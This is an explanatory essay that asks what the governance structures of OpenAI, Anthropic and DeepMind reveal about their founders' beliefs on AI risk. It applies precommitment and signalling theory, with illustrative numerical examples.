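# What the governance structures of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind reveal about their founders' beliefs on AI risk

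## What limits did the founders of leading AI labs place on themselves?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build some of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Founders of all three said, before their companies existed or soon after, that the technology could lead to human extinction. They also set up or sought unusual legal arrangements to limit what they, their investors or their owners could do with it. OpenAI put a nonprofit in control of its business and capped investors' profits. Anthropic gave a group of outside trustees the power to choose most of its directors. DeepMind's founders wanted a board to review the safety and ethics of their work once Google owned the company.

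Few of their competitors have anything similar. The AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of AI, describes the legal structure of eight developers and lists four of them, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, as ordinary for-profit companies. Elon Musk's xAI wrote a public purpose into its charter in 2023 and quietly removed it in May 2024.

### The companies and their founders' warnings

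Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind, the oldest of the three labs, in London in 2010 to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do practically any cognitive task a human can. Google bought it in early 2014 for about US$500 million, according to NZEDGE's *Computers Number One Risk to Humanity Says NZ Scientist*, and agreed as part of the deal to create an AI safety and ethics review board.

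Legg had already called AI his "number 1 risk for this century" in a 2011 interview with the online forum LessWrong. NZEDGE also highlighted his remark that human extinction would probably occur eventually. The remark is less alarming in context, because Legg distinguished extinction at some point in the next million years from extinction within a year of human-level AI. He put the chance of extinction within that year at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and added that nobody had a good estimate. Legg told TIME that he used to raise AGI and its risks with people to see how they reacted, because many found the subject "completely bonkers".

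OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, with Musk and Sam Altman as co-chairs. Its founders, who also included Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, promised to advance AI for the benefit of humanity as a whole and to spread the gains widely. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) quoted and attacked this aim within days of the launch. Earlier that year, Altman had written in a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but less likely to kill everyone. A later LessWrong post, *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence*, reproduces the post as one of the clearest statements of the danger from anyone at an AGI company.

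Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023). They planned to start with research and expected commercial value to follow "down the road", according to an early interview, Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*. In July 2017, when he worked on safety at OpenAI, Dario Amodei told Robert Wiblin (2017), in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, that he could see no reason in principle why an AGI could not destroy humanity, if it were powerful enough and people had handled safety badly enough.

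The three warnings differ in strength. Altman ranked AI above every other threat to human survival. Legg ranked it first for the century but would not commit to a number. Amodei called extinction a tail risk, disagreed with those who thought it the default outcome, and said the most likely outcome might be that things turn out totally fine. He compared safety work to installing a fire alarm, which makes sense even if most smoke comes from a barbecue. Any test of whether a founder acted on his beliefs has to start from what he said, because a limit that would look timid from Altman in 2015 might be proportionate from Amodei in 2017.

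### Who decides in a company, and for whom

A company's board of directors hires and fires the chief executive, approves the largest decisions and supervises the executives. OpenAI's board used the strongest of these powers on 17 November 2023, when it fired Altman. He returned four days later (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*), and most of the directors who had voted him out soon left. A board can therefore have a legal power and still be unable to enforce its decision. Even so, the right to choose directors is the most important formal power over a company, and in an ordinary company it belongs to the shareholders.

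Directors owe a *fiduciary duty*, the legal obligation of anyone who manages other people's affairs to act carefully and loyally for those people's benefit rather than their own. The important question is who the beneficiaries are. In *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024) write that the norm in Delaware, where most large US companies incorporate, is that shareholders' financial return should prevail if safety and profit conflict. In practice, courts seldom second-guess directors under the "business judgment rule", which leaves a safety-minded board considerable discretion, though McDonnell and Rozenshtein think that other legal and cultural pressures push managers back towards profit.

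A share normally combines a claim on the company's money with a vote. A company can separate the two by issuing several *classes* of share, each with its own mix. Founders of technology companies often do this to raise money from the public without giving up control, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, places Anthropic in that tradition, along with the New York Times. Anthropic has five classes of common stock and offered only one to the public. Its prospectus, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), sets them out:

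- Class A, the class on sale, carries one vote a share and a full claim on the money.
- Class N carries the same claim on the money but no vote, except where the law insists on one. Its holders are mainly strategic business partners.
- Class F is a single share with no claim on the money and 50.1% of the votes on general matters. It belongs to a company whose members are the seven co-founders.
- Class T, also without any claim on the money, lets the trustees elect a majority of the directors.
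- Class E gives employees other than the founders a vote on certain limited matters, and again no money.

Anthropic's share classes limit its founders' power in some ways and protect it in others. The board has seven seats. The trustees fill four of them through Class T, which takes power away from both founders and investors. The other three go to a general vote, in which the founders' single Class F share outweighs all the others combined. In November 2026 Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million Class A shares at $83 each, an offering of about $81 billion, but the investors who put in that money cannot fill one seat against the founders' wishes.

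An organisation's legal form also matters because it determines whom the directors serve. An ordinary company has owners and may pay its profits out to them. A nonprofit has no owners, so no shareholders can vote out or sue its directors. It must put any surplus back into its stated purpose, and its board usually picks its own successors. This makes the board independent, but a nonprofit cannot sell shares to raise the enormous amounts of capital that AI research needs. McDonnell and Rozenshtein explain that when donations fell short, OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that people could invest in.

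A *public benefit corporation* (PBC) falls between the two. It can pay shareholders, but its directors must balance their financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Anthropic states in its prospectus that its purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. McDonnell and Rozenshtein doubt that the PBC form does much by itself, because a company can treat its public purpose as a pretext.

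A company can also limit its investors' returns. Under the *capped profit* arrangement that OpenAI adopted in 2019, investors could receive only a fixed multiple of what they had put in, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit. If the multiple were ten, an investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $100 million, even if the stake came to be worth a billion. The idea was that investors would press less hard for profits they could not keep. The legal scholar Gad Weiss is sceptical in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (2026), because many of the largest investors in AI are technology companies that want early access to the technology or customers for their own products, and a cap on returns does not affect those motives.

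### The limits and their state in December 2026

All these devices create or support a *mission guardian*, a person or body that investors do not choose and that can override them to protect the company's stated purpose. The table lists OpenAI's nonprofit control and its profit cap separately because they fared differently.

| Structure | Date | Whom it limited | Who could enforce it | Status in December 2026 |
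|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's safety and ethics review board | 2014, as a term of the sale to Google | Google as the new owner, and DeepMind's own research | The board, which Google itself had to create | The Future of Life Institute lists Google DeepMind as a for-profit part of Google |
| OpenAI's nonprofit control | 2015; from 2019 it extended over a for-profit company | Executives and investors | The nonprofit's board, which picked its own successors | Survives in a new form: the OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of the business, now a PBC, and appoints and removes all its directors |
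| OpenAI's profit cap | 2019 | Investors, and employees with a financial stake | The nonprofit, which had a right to the excess | Ended in October 2025, when ordinary shares replaced capped returns |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | 2023 | Stockholders, founders included, in their choice of directors | Trustees with no financial stake in the company | Can elect and remove four of seven directors; founders and employees together can overrule it |

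The OpenAI Foundation is the original nonprofit under a new name, and the October 2025 change is known as the *recapitalisation*. The Foundation owns about a quarter of the business but chooses the whole board, which is another case of voting power being out of proportion to ownership. Its shares and rights to further shares were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), so the body responsible for the mission also has a very large stake in commercial success.

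Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and a special class of stock that the company created as it closed a funding round. The trustees' right to elect directors started small and increased over time, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). The last clause of that row, on who can overrule the trust, follows the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's reading of the company's filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). Mowshowitz expects the founders to go on running Anthropic indefinitely.

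Stock market investors are now a new audience for these arrangements. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. In June, OpenAI had filed confidentially for a possible listing, though it said it had not decided when to go ahead (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*).

Some of these limits fell on people other than the founders who proposed them. DeepMind's founders were selling their company, and the review board would have restrained the buyer at least as much as it restrained them. OpenAI's profit cap restrained investors and staff. Altman had repeatedly said, including to the US Senate, that he owned no part of OpenAI, and by that account the cap took nothing from him directly. But the nonprofit board could dismiss him, and did. Anthropic's founders gave up the choice of most directors but kept a majority of the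 general votes. Each arrangement was only partly *self-binding*, which means accepting a rule, or giving another body a power, that limits what one can do later.

### What the structures might be evidence of

Founders' public statements are weak evidence of how likely they think a catastrophe is. A warning about extinction can attract worried researchers, reassure officials or make a young company sound important, whether or not the speaker believes it. Amodei told Wiblin in 2017 that he had no interest in getting rich from AGI. He may well have meant it, but he worked for a nonprofit of about 55 people that had no shares to give him, so he gave up nothing by saying so.

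A legal structure looks like more promising evidence because founders can lose money or control by adopting it. Investors may pay less for a share whose returns are capped, and a founder who lets outsiders choose the board may later be overruled or removed. Both OpenAI and Anthropic gave safety as a main reason for accepting such drawbacks. But founders may give up little if they keep a way out of the structure, or if the people meant to enforce it never act. The structure can also help the business if customers and recruits prefer a company that seems to have limited its own power. These possibilities make it harder to infer what founders believed from their decision to build one.

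Later loosening of the limits makes the founders' beliefs harder to infer. *Loosening* means any change that weakens a limit, including removal, amendment, non-use and replacement by a softer rule. The table already includes one removal. Three founders could sign the same amendment for different reasons. One may have stopped fearing catastrophe, another may fear it as much as ever but need another hundred billion dollars to keep competing, and a third may have seen the guardian fail and decided that the design was wrong. The other half of the question is whether anything in the record distinguishes these motives.

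## Why would a rational founder limit their own future choices?

The literature on self-binding, often called *precommitment*, describes two situations in which people can do better by limiting their own future choices. They may expect to want the wrong thing later, or they may lose out now because others can foresee what they will do later. Outside these situations, an extra option usually does no harm, because someone who does not want it can ignore it, so founders who fear what AI might do would have reason to keep every power they have and use it well.

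### Expecting to want the wrong thing

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast, plug their own ears with wax and keep rowing whatever he orders. A *Ulysses contract* is any arrangement that a person makes now to keep themselves from acting on a temptation they foresee. *Ulysses Rebound* (Rothwell, 2025) explains that Jon Elster, the philosopher who wrote *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), required the person to start some process in the outside world, so a private resolution does not qualify.

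The economist Thomas Schelling said in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982) that he would pay extra for a hotel room with the television disconnected, because he knew he would want to watch the late movie. He distinguished this from ordinary planning, such as booking a ski holiday in summer to satisfy the wishes one will have in winter. The hotel guest wants to defeat his later wishes, or as Schelling put it, "I now prefer to frustrate my later preferences." The distinction matters for founders because binding themselves makes sense only against a change of mind that they would now disown. If new evidence shows that a product is safe, releasing it may be right by their present standards, and they have no reason to prevent that.

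People's preferences can change over time for several reasons. The first that Elster discusses in *Ulises revisitado*, an essay in Spanish, is passion, in which he includes greed and fear. Another is how people value future rewards. Economists usually assume that each extra year of waiting reduces a reward's value by the same proportion, so someone who prefers one plan to another today will still prefer it later. Many psychologists think people instead divide a reward by 1 + *kt*, where *t* is the delay and *k* is a constant. Suppose *k* is 1 and a founder can release a product in five years for a reward of 60, or spend a sixth year on safety work and receive 100. Today the early release is worth 60/6, or 10, and the later one 100/7, or about 14, so the founder plans to wait. After five years, the early release is worth 60 and the later one only 50, so the founder now prefers to release early,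 even without new information or the influence of passion.

A person's values can also change permanently. Elster briefly cites Derek Parfit's example of a young Russian nobleman who intends to give the land he will inherit to the peasants, but expects to lose his ideals as he gets older. He therefore signs the land away in advance, in a document that only his wife can revoke. Founders who suspect that wealth and success will change them are in much the same position.

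### Losing out because others can foresee

A founder whose values never change may still need to limit their own future choices. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain where the government would prefer that nobody built houses. Once people have built them, the government's best choice is to pay for dams and levees. People know this, so they build. The government's plan not to protect houses there is *time-inconsistent*, meaning that it is the best plan at the start but no longer the best when the time comes to carry it out.

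Kydland and Prescott show that choosing the best action at each moment generally gives a worse result than following a good rule. The exceptions are when later policy does not affect what people do earlier, or when what they do earlier does not affect the outcome. They stress that policymakers need not be "stupid or evil" to get the worse result. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, notes that the problem arises even in a society of identical households, where nobody's goals conflict.

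Elster applies the same logic to companies. A firm may promise to protect its longest-serving workers if it has to make layoffs, but in a crisis it will want to keep the most productive ones. Workers who foresee this leave sooner, which makes a crisis more likely. The firm may therefore gain from a trade union strong enough to make it keep the promise. An AI company that recruits safety researchers by promising to halt dangerous work has a similar problem. Once they have done the research, keeping the promise only costs the company money.

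Giving up options can also help in a negotiation. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagines a buyer who would pay $20,000 for a house but makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000. The seller now has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. Schelling argued more generally that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". A founder whose charter forbids certain concessions can truthfully tell an investor that they are not available. Founders can therefore have good commercial reasons to limit themselves even if they fear neither AI nor their own weakness.

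### When a binding device is worth its price

Suppose a founder has a product that looks dangerous and must decide a year from now whether to release it. By the founder's current values, halting scores 0. Release would bring a payoff worth 40, but if the product really is dangerous, it would also do harm worth 100, for a total of −60. So today the founder wants to halt the product if it is dangerous.

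In a year the payoff from releasing the product will be close, perhaps as an investor's offer that depends on release, and the founder may give it much more weight. If the payoff then feels worth 120, releasing a dangerous product will look 20 points better than halting, although by today's values it is still 60 points worse. The founder will prefer release if the payoff feels worth more than 100, and puts the chance of that at 50%.

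The founder can pay 10, in legal work and worse terms from investors, for a device that will block the release and that nobody can undo. If the product is certain to be dangerous, the device has a 50% chance of preventing a loss of 60. It is therefore worth 30, so the founder should buy it.

The answer is less clear if the product may turn out to be safe. If the founder will learn whether it is safe before deciding, a bound founder would have to forgo the 40 that an unbound one would gain by releasing a safe product. If *p* is the chance of a decisive temptation and *q* is the chance that halting is a mistake, the net value of the device is 60*p*(1 − *q*) − 40*q* − 10. The table gives some results.

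| Chance of a decisive temptation | 10% chance that halting is a mistake | 30% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −3.2 | −13.6 | −24 |
| 50% | 13 | −1 | −15 |
| 90% | 34.6 | 15.8 | −3 |

A founder who expects strong temptation should accept fairly rigid limits on their future choices. But if halting is as likely as not to be a mistake, a binding commitment to halt is a bad choice even when temptation is almost certain. Two founders who fear catastrophe equally could reasonably make opposite choices, because one trusts their own future judgement more or expects to learn more.

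A larger expected temptation strengthens the case for binding only up to a point, because many real devices penalise an option instead of removing it. Suppose a device imposes a penalty that the later founder counts as 30. It will stop a founder to whom the payoff feels worth between 100 and 130. Below that range the founder would have halted anyway, and above it the founder will accept the penalty and release the product. Elster similarly distinguishes a sober former cocaine user, whom the threat of disgrace may restrain, from someone already under the influence, who may ignore it. He describes a mother who, before a party with crack cocaine, gives a friend the money she needs for the coming week and tells the friend not to return it before Monday, however much she begs. AI companies have grown so fast that a penalty that looked severe at the start may be trivial by the time it applies.

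### What a working device needs

Elster also quotes Schelling's account of a clinic in Denver that treated cocaine addiction. Patients could write a letter confessing their drug use, leave it with the clinic and agree to random laboratory tests. If a test found cocaine, the clinic posted the letter. One doctor addressed his to the state's medical examiners and asked them to revoke his licence. This arrangement has the four things that a working device needs:

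- a defined trigger, which is the positive test;
- an enforcer with no stake in the forbidden act, which is the clinic;
- information for the enforcer, which comes from the random tests;
- no easy exit, because the clinic keeps the letter.

An AI company will find all four harder to arrange. Kydland and Prescott recommend simple rules, so that everyone can see when a policymaker breaks one. A promise to halt if a product is "too dangerous" fails that standard, because it leaves the argument over what counts as too dangerous until the founder has most reason to argue badly. But AI developers cannot list every danger in advance. Governments have the same problem with monetary policy. Elster writes that a monetary rule covering every contingency would be impossibly complex. Many governments have instead given the decision to an independent central bank with a stated aim, such as stable prices.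 A mission guardian at an AI company is more like a central bank than a drug test. Without a precise trigger, a great deal depends on who the guardians are and what they know.

People chosen to enforce a restriction may agree to lift it if they stand to gain. In Schelling's house example, the seller could offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet. The third party would earn nothing from a sale at $16,000, so they have good reason to accept. Schelling's remedy is an enforcer who is hard to reach, or whose business depends on a reputation for never renegotiating. Trustees who own shares in an AI company, or hope to work for it later, would be poor enforcers because they too could gain from lifting the restriction.

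Whoever enforces a precommitment needs information, which is easy to overlook in the original story. *Ulysses Unbound* (Pelc, 2026), an essay that shares its title with Elster's second book on the subject, asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. Homer's crew had it fairly easy, since they could plug their ears and row until the Sirens were out of earshot. Rothwell discusses a harder case from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, in which a drinker gives a friend his car keys and later that evening his child falls ill. The friend now has to use judgement, so the drinker no longer controls how the arrangement works. Rothwell replies that losing control is the purpose of precommitment and that nobody promised it would always lead to the best outcome. That reply is fair for car keys, but it helps less when the enforcer has to judge whether an AI system is dangerous. An AI company's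 guardians need information to make that judgement, and much of it comes from the executives they may have to overrule.

Complete power makes the fourth requirement impossible to meet. Elster writes that when China allowed private farming in the 1980s, farmers did not know whether the policy would last, and often spent their profits on luxuries instead of reinvesting them. The country's leaders may have wanted to promise not to interfere, but they could not make the promise credible because nobody could stop them from breaking it. A founder who can rewrite the company's charter without anyone else's consent has the same problem, even if they are sincere.

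### Whom does a founder's charter bind?

In *Ulysses and the Sirens*, Elster suggested that regular elections could be a way for voters to protect themselves from their own impulses. He later called this a mistake. In the *Preface and Acknowledgments* to *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) credits the historian Jens Arup Seip with the remark that changed his mind: "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster thought this too stark but closer to the truth than his earlier view, and he pointed out that even Ulysses put wax in the rowers' ears.

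Elster's examples in *Ulises revisitado* show how a constitution can bind people other than those who wrote it. The French constitution of 1791 barred the king from stationing troops within about 59 kilometres of the legislature without its consent. The king, who had brought soldiers to Versailles two years earlier, had no say in the clause. Elster also imagines a 51% majority that favours property rights and expects to become a minority. It writes those rights into the constitution and requires a 67% vote to remove them, binding its opponents without giving up anything it wanted. Genuine self-binding also occurs. Hungary's constitution-makers of 1989–90 deliberately created a court that could strike down parliament's laws.

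Elster also doubted whether constitutions can bind anyone, since nothing outside a society can enforce them. Rothwell thinks Elster set the standard too high. In his first book, Elster had listed penalties for an action among the most useful forms of self-binding. Smokers who tell their friends they have quit can still smoke, but they will face sarcastic comments. In any case, a company is easier to bind than a country, because outside courts can enforce its charter.

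Seip's remark applies to founders as well. A charter binds a founder who expects to stay in charge and cannot amend it alone. If the founder expects to leave in a few years, it mostly binds successors, who had no part in writing it. A limit on profits, like OpenAI's cap, binds investors and staff who hold shares, though staff may have less power than investors to negotiate something in return. A founder who is convinced that AI is dangerous, and just as convinced of their own good judgement, has good reason to bind everyone else. A charter that restrains only successors and investors may therefore come from real fear of the technology, but it is not evidence that the founder expected to be tempted.

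### Why an honest founder may keep an exit

A binding commitment can do harm even when it works as intended. Norway once allowed people with drug problems to enter hospital on the condition that they could not leave for three weeks. Elster points out that a sensible patient might refuse, because the staff would treat a real emergency at work as another excuse. At the US constitutional convention in 1787, George Mason said he had a "mortal hatred" of paper money but would not forbid it, since he could not foresee every emergency. Lawyers express the same fear when they say that a constitution is not a suicide pact. Elster replies, in a passage Rothwell quotes, that a constitution loose enough to avoid becoming a suicide pact may also fail to prevent suicide.

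Some evidence suggests that rigidity is harmful in practice. Huq reports in *The Function of Article V* that comparative studies find a strong correlation between inflexible constitutional texts and constitutional failure, although he argues that America's strict amendment rule may have had an important use.

The numerical example shows why a founder who expects to learn may want a way out of a binding commitment. With a 50% chance of temptation and a 30% chance that halting is a mistake, the unbreakable device was worth −1, so the founder should have refused it. Suppose instead that an independent body can lift the block. It correctly clears three out of four safe products, but a tempted founder can talk it into releasing one dangerous product in ten. The expected benefit of stopping dangerous releases falls from 21 to 18.9, while the expected loss from blocking safe ones falls from 12 to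 3. Subtracting the device's cost of 10 leaves a value of 5.9, so the founder should now buy it.

An exit clause therefore does not prove bad faith by itself. Who can use it matters much more. If the tempted founder can lift the block alone, it prevents nothing and the founder has wasted 10 points.

The conditions for ending a commitment also matter. Norway's parliament cannot propose and adopt a constitutional amendment in the same term, and Kydland and Prescott suggest that changes to economic rules might take effect only after two years. Such a delay can outlast a sudden enthusiasm or a single tempting offer, but it is little use against commercial pressure that continues for a decade. Requiring a large majority offers little protection if everyone who can vote would profit from ending the commitment. Anthropic's failsafe, which lets a large majority of stockholders change or end its trust,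 has this weakness to the extent that those stockholders would gain from doing so.

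## When is a governance structure good evidence of what its founder believes?

An act is good evidence of a belief if people who hold the belief would do it and others would not. Even an expensive act can fail this test. If a trust costs a company $50 million in lost investment but brings in $100 million from customers who like the idea, a founder with no fear of AI would set one up too. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s under the name *signalling*.

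### Spence's model

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) used a small example to show how an employer can pick out able applicants when everyone claims to be able. Some workers produce 1 unit and others produce 2. The employer cannot tell them apart before hiring, but can see how much education each applicant has. Education makes nobody more productive in this example, but *y* units of it cost the able workers *y*/2 and the others *y*.

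Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches a threshold and 1 to everyone else, so reaching the threshold raises a worker's wage by 1. If the threshold is 1.5, reaching it costs an able worker 0.75, so they do it. It would cost a less able worker 1.5, so they don't. Any threshold between 1 and 2 separates the two groups in this way. The employer then judges each applicant correctly, so nobody has a reason to change what they do.

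A signal stops being informative if everyone finds it worth acquiring. Suppose half the workers are able, and the employer pays 1.5 to anyone with at least 0.4 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Both able and less able workers then get the education because the raise of 0.5 exceeds its cost for either group, so the employer learns nothing about their ability. Spence noted that such a useless job requirement could last indefinitely. A governance structure could become a similarly uninformative requirement if every AI company needed it to hire good researchers.

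In the example, education is an informative signal even though it is unproductive. Similarly, a trust could be excellent evidence that a founder fears AI and still protect nobody. Weiss mainly argues that such structures are poor safeguards, which does not settle whether the founders were sincere. He also argues that their strangeness may put off investors and talented staff. If he is right, the structures are a worse idea for the public but better evidence of sincerity, because a founder who was not worried about AI would have more reason to avoid them.

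In Spence's model, employers hire many people, find out how productive each one is and correct their beliefs. Observers of AI companies can't do this, because only a handful of founders have led frontier AI labs and nobody can look up what they really believed. Observers have to work out from the incentives which kinds of founder would have adopted a given structure.

### Worried and unworried founders

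Worried and unworried founders may face the same legal bill but value the protection it buys differently. In the earlier example, a founder can pay 10 for a device that blocks a product's release. For a worried founder, who was sure that the product was dangerous and had a 50% chance of being tempted to release it, the device was worth 20 after subtracting the 10. An unworried founder, who is sure that the product is safe and expects to gain 40 from releasing it, would lose that 40 as well as the 10.

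The unworried founder will therefore adopt the device only if it brings side benefits, such as easier recruitment, worth more than 50. The threshold is lower if somebody can lift the block. The second row of the table uses the independent body from the earlier example, which approves most safe products and stops most dangerous ones.

| Who can lift the block | Net value to a worried founder | Net value to an unworried founder | Side benefits that would persuade the unworried founder |
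|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | +20 | −50 | More than 50 |
| An independent body | +17 | −20 | More than 20 |
| The founder alone | −10 | −10 | More than 10 |

In the last row the device never blocks anything. Both founders lose 10 and gain the same side benefits, so they make the same choice and an observer learns nothing about either. An exit that founders can use alone destroys both the protection and the evidence, while an exit controlled by independent people only weakens the evidence.

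In the example, agreeing to guardians who sometimes delay safe products is, oddly, better evidence of fear than agreeing to guardians who never make mistakes. Such perfect guardians would clear every safe product, so an unworried founder would lose only the 10 that the device costs.

### Why the nonprofit form reassures people

OpenAI started as a nonprofit, a form that can win people's trust whatever the founders think about AI. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann explained why in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980). *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, a 2025 article in the Columbia Law Review, still describes his account as the leading economic theory of why nonprofits exist.

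Hansmann called the underlying problem *contract failure*, meaning that people cannot easily check whether they got what they paid for. *Assessing the "Contract Failure" Explanation for Nonprofit Organizations and Their Tax-Exempt Status* gives famine relief in a foreign country and nursing care as examples. The owner of a business could provide less food or worse care and keep the savings. A nonprofit's managers may not distribute its surplus to themselves, so they have less to gain from cheating, and donors and customers have more reason to trust them. AI safety is at least as hard to check from outside, so people who gave money to OpenAI in 2015 for research that would benefit humanity were in much the same position as donors to famine relief.

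Hansmann's contract-failure theory has had critics for decades. *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* argues that contract failure helps to explain nonprofits that depend on donors but confuses the analysis of nonprofits that serve customers. OpenAI has had both donors and customers. People who pay for ChatGPT can judge its answers, but they cannot judge whether OpenAI took risks with other people's safety to produce them. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) finds that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy than for-profits. It also objects to the method of comparing what nonprofit and for-profit managers would gain personally from cheating. Managers may also want prestige, influence or a bigger organisation, and a ban on distributing profits does not remove those motives.

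Even if Hansmann is right, choosing a nonprofit is weak evidence that a founder fears AI. People who run famine charities choose the form because donors want reassurance, and founders of an AI lab that needs donations have the same reason. The lab's founders do give up the right to share in the profits, but that is a large sacrifice only if they expected large profits and could have raised the money another way.

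### Four ways for a signal to cost something

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied signalling to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Most of it concerns governments, but one of its three case studies covers companies that release large language models. The report defines costly signals as statements or actions that the sender cannot back down from without political, reputational or financial loss. Strictly, that definition fits promises better than money already spent, which is gone whether or not the sender backs down, but the report covers both.

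The table's four kinds of signal come from the study of international relations. James Fearon described two of them, and Quek derived the other two in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) by asking when the sender incurs the cost and whether the cost depends on what the sender does later. The table's last column applies all four to the governance of an AI company.

| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Does the cost depend on later conduct? | An example from CSET | A possible example in company governance |
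|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only for breaking the commitment | A public commitment to test AI models | A charter that exposes the company to lawsuits if it abandons its purpose |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Large investments in testing facilities | Legal fees, and a lower price for shares already sold |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Continuing verification of AI systems | Revenue lost for as long as a model stays unreleased |
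| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, the sender can recover some of the cost by following through | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret | A cash reserve that would pay the staff during a halt |

Most real signals mix several kinds. Quek gives the example of an American nuclear base in an allied country, which costs money to build and to maintain each year. The yearly costs are a less reliable signal because the sender may stop paying them, so the sender may also need to tie its hands by making it harder to stop. A profit cap has the same weakness, because investors lose nothing when it starts and later lose returns above the cap only if it still exists when their returns reach it.

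Quek also tested the four kinds of cost in an online experiment. In it, 1,707 American adults read about a country that threatened war over territory, and rated how likely it was to carry out the threat. The threat cost the country 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. At a cost of 10, all four kinds made the threat more believable. At a cost of 2, only reducible costs did. The experiment measured what the public found convincing, which may differ from what is true and from what would convince an investor. But it suggests that a modest sacrifice may do little to make people believe a founder.

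### What CSET said about OpenAI and Anthropic

In a report, Imbrie, Daniels and Toner compared two acts by AI companies. The passage later caused a quarrel inside OpenAI, where Toner sat on the board. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a *system card*, a document about the model's risks and the tests OpenAI had run. Researchers who wanted to understand those risks received it well. The three writers judged it less successful as a broader signal of commitment to safety, because OpenAI's release of ChatGPT four months earlier had made competitors hurry. Google created a "green lane" to get products through its internal reviews faster.

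OpenAI meant ChatGPT to be a low-key research preview and was not trying to signal its attitude to safety. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* draws the general lesson that not all signals are intentional. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, similarly argues that outsiders can draw conclusions from everything a company visibly does, whether or not the company meant it as a message. A founder's legal structures are therefore only part of the evidence about that founder.

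Anthropic did better in the comparison. It had held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company released a similarly capable product, and the report classed the revenue it gave up as an installment cost. According to NDTV, Dario Amodei has since said on a podcast that Anthropic had an early version of Claude before ChatGPT came out in 2022, and did not release it for fear of starting a race. Claude came out in March 2023, and Anthropic missed out on a lead in the market because of the delay.

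Anthropic made a similar choice in April 2026. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, the company published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, and gave only selected partners access to the model. In June, Anthropic announced a model of the same class, with safeguards, for general use.

Both delays cost Anthropic sales, which a founder with no fear of AI would have had less reason to accept. But outsiders cannot tell how ready the 2022 model was, and a reputation for caution is valuable to a company that sells to careful customers. The executives could also end either delay whenever they chose, so these decisions are evidence of what they wanted at the time, but not of a willingness to let someone else overrule them.

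### Putting numbers on the inference

Spence described an employer's learning as a move from prior to posterior probabilities, meaning beliefs before and after new evidence. Bayes' rule gives the size of the move:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance that a worried founder adopts the structure ÷ chance that an unworried founder does)

The fraction in brackets is the *likelihood ratio*. Here, "worried" means that a founder puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more. Suppose an observer starts out 50% sure that a founder is worried. This is like drawing one founder at random from a group of 200, of whom 100 are worried.

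Suppose that the structure is expensive and brings few other benefits, so 40 of the worried founders adopt it and only two of the others do. Then 40 of the 42 adopters are worried, and the observer should be 95% sure that a founder who adopts it is worried. Now suppose that the structure has the same charter but also has commercial and political uses, so 70 worried founders and 60 unworried ones adopt it. Only 70 of the 130 adopters are worried, so the observer should move from 50% to just 54%.

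| Why founders adopt the structure | Worried founders who adopt it | Unworried founders who adopt it | Likelihood ratio | Chance that an adopter is worried | Chance that a non-adopter is worried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost entirely from fear | 40% | 2% | 20 | 95% | 38% |
| From fear and for other benefits | 50% | 20% | 2.5 | 71% | 38% |
| Mostly for other benefits | 70% | 60% | 1.2 | 54% | 43% |

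All these percentages are invented, and nobody has the data to replace them with measured ones. They do show which facts to look for. An unworried founder might adopt a limit for at least three other reasons:

- Many of the best AI researchers care about safety, and some will accept an offer more readily from a company with a credible mission.
- Regulators may leave a company alone if it already seems to restrain itself.
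- A guardian that investors do not choose can protect founders from investors, especially if the founders pick its first members.
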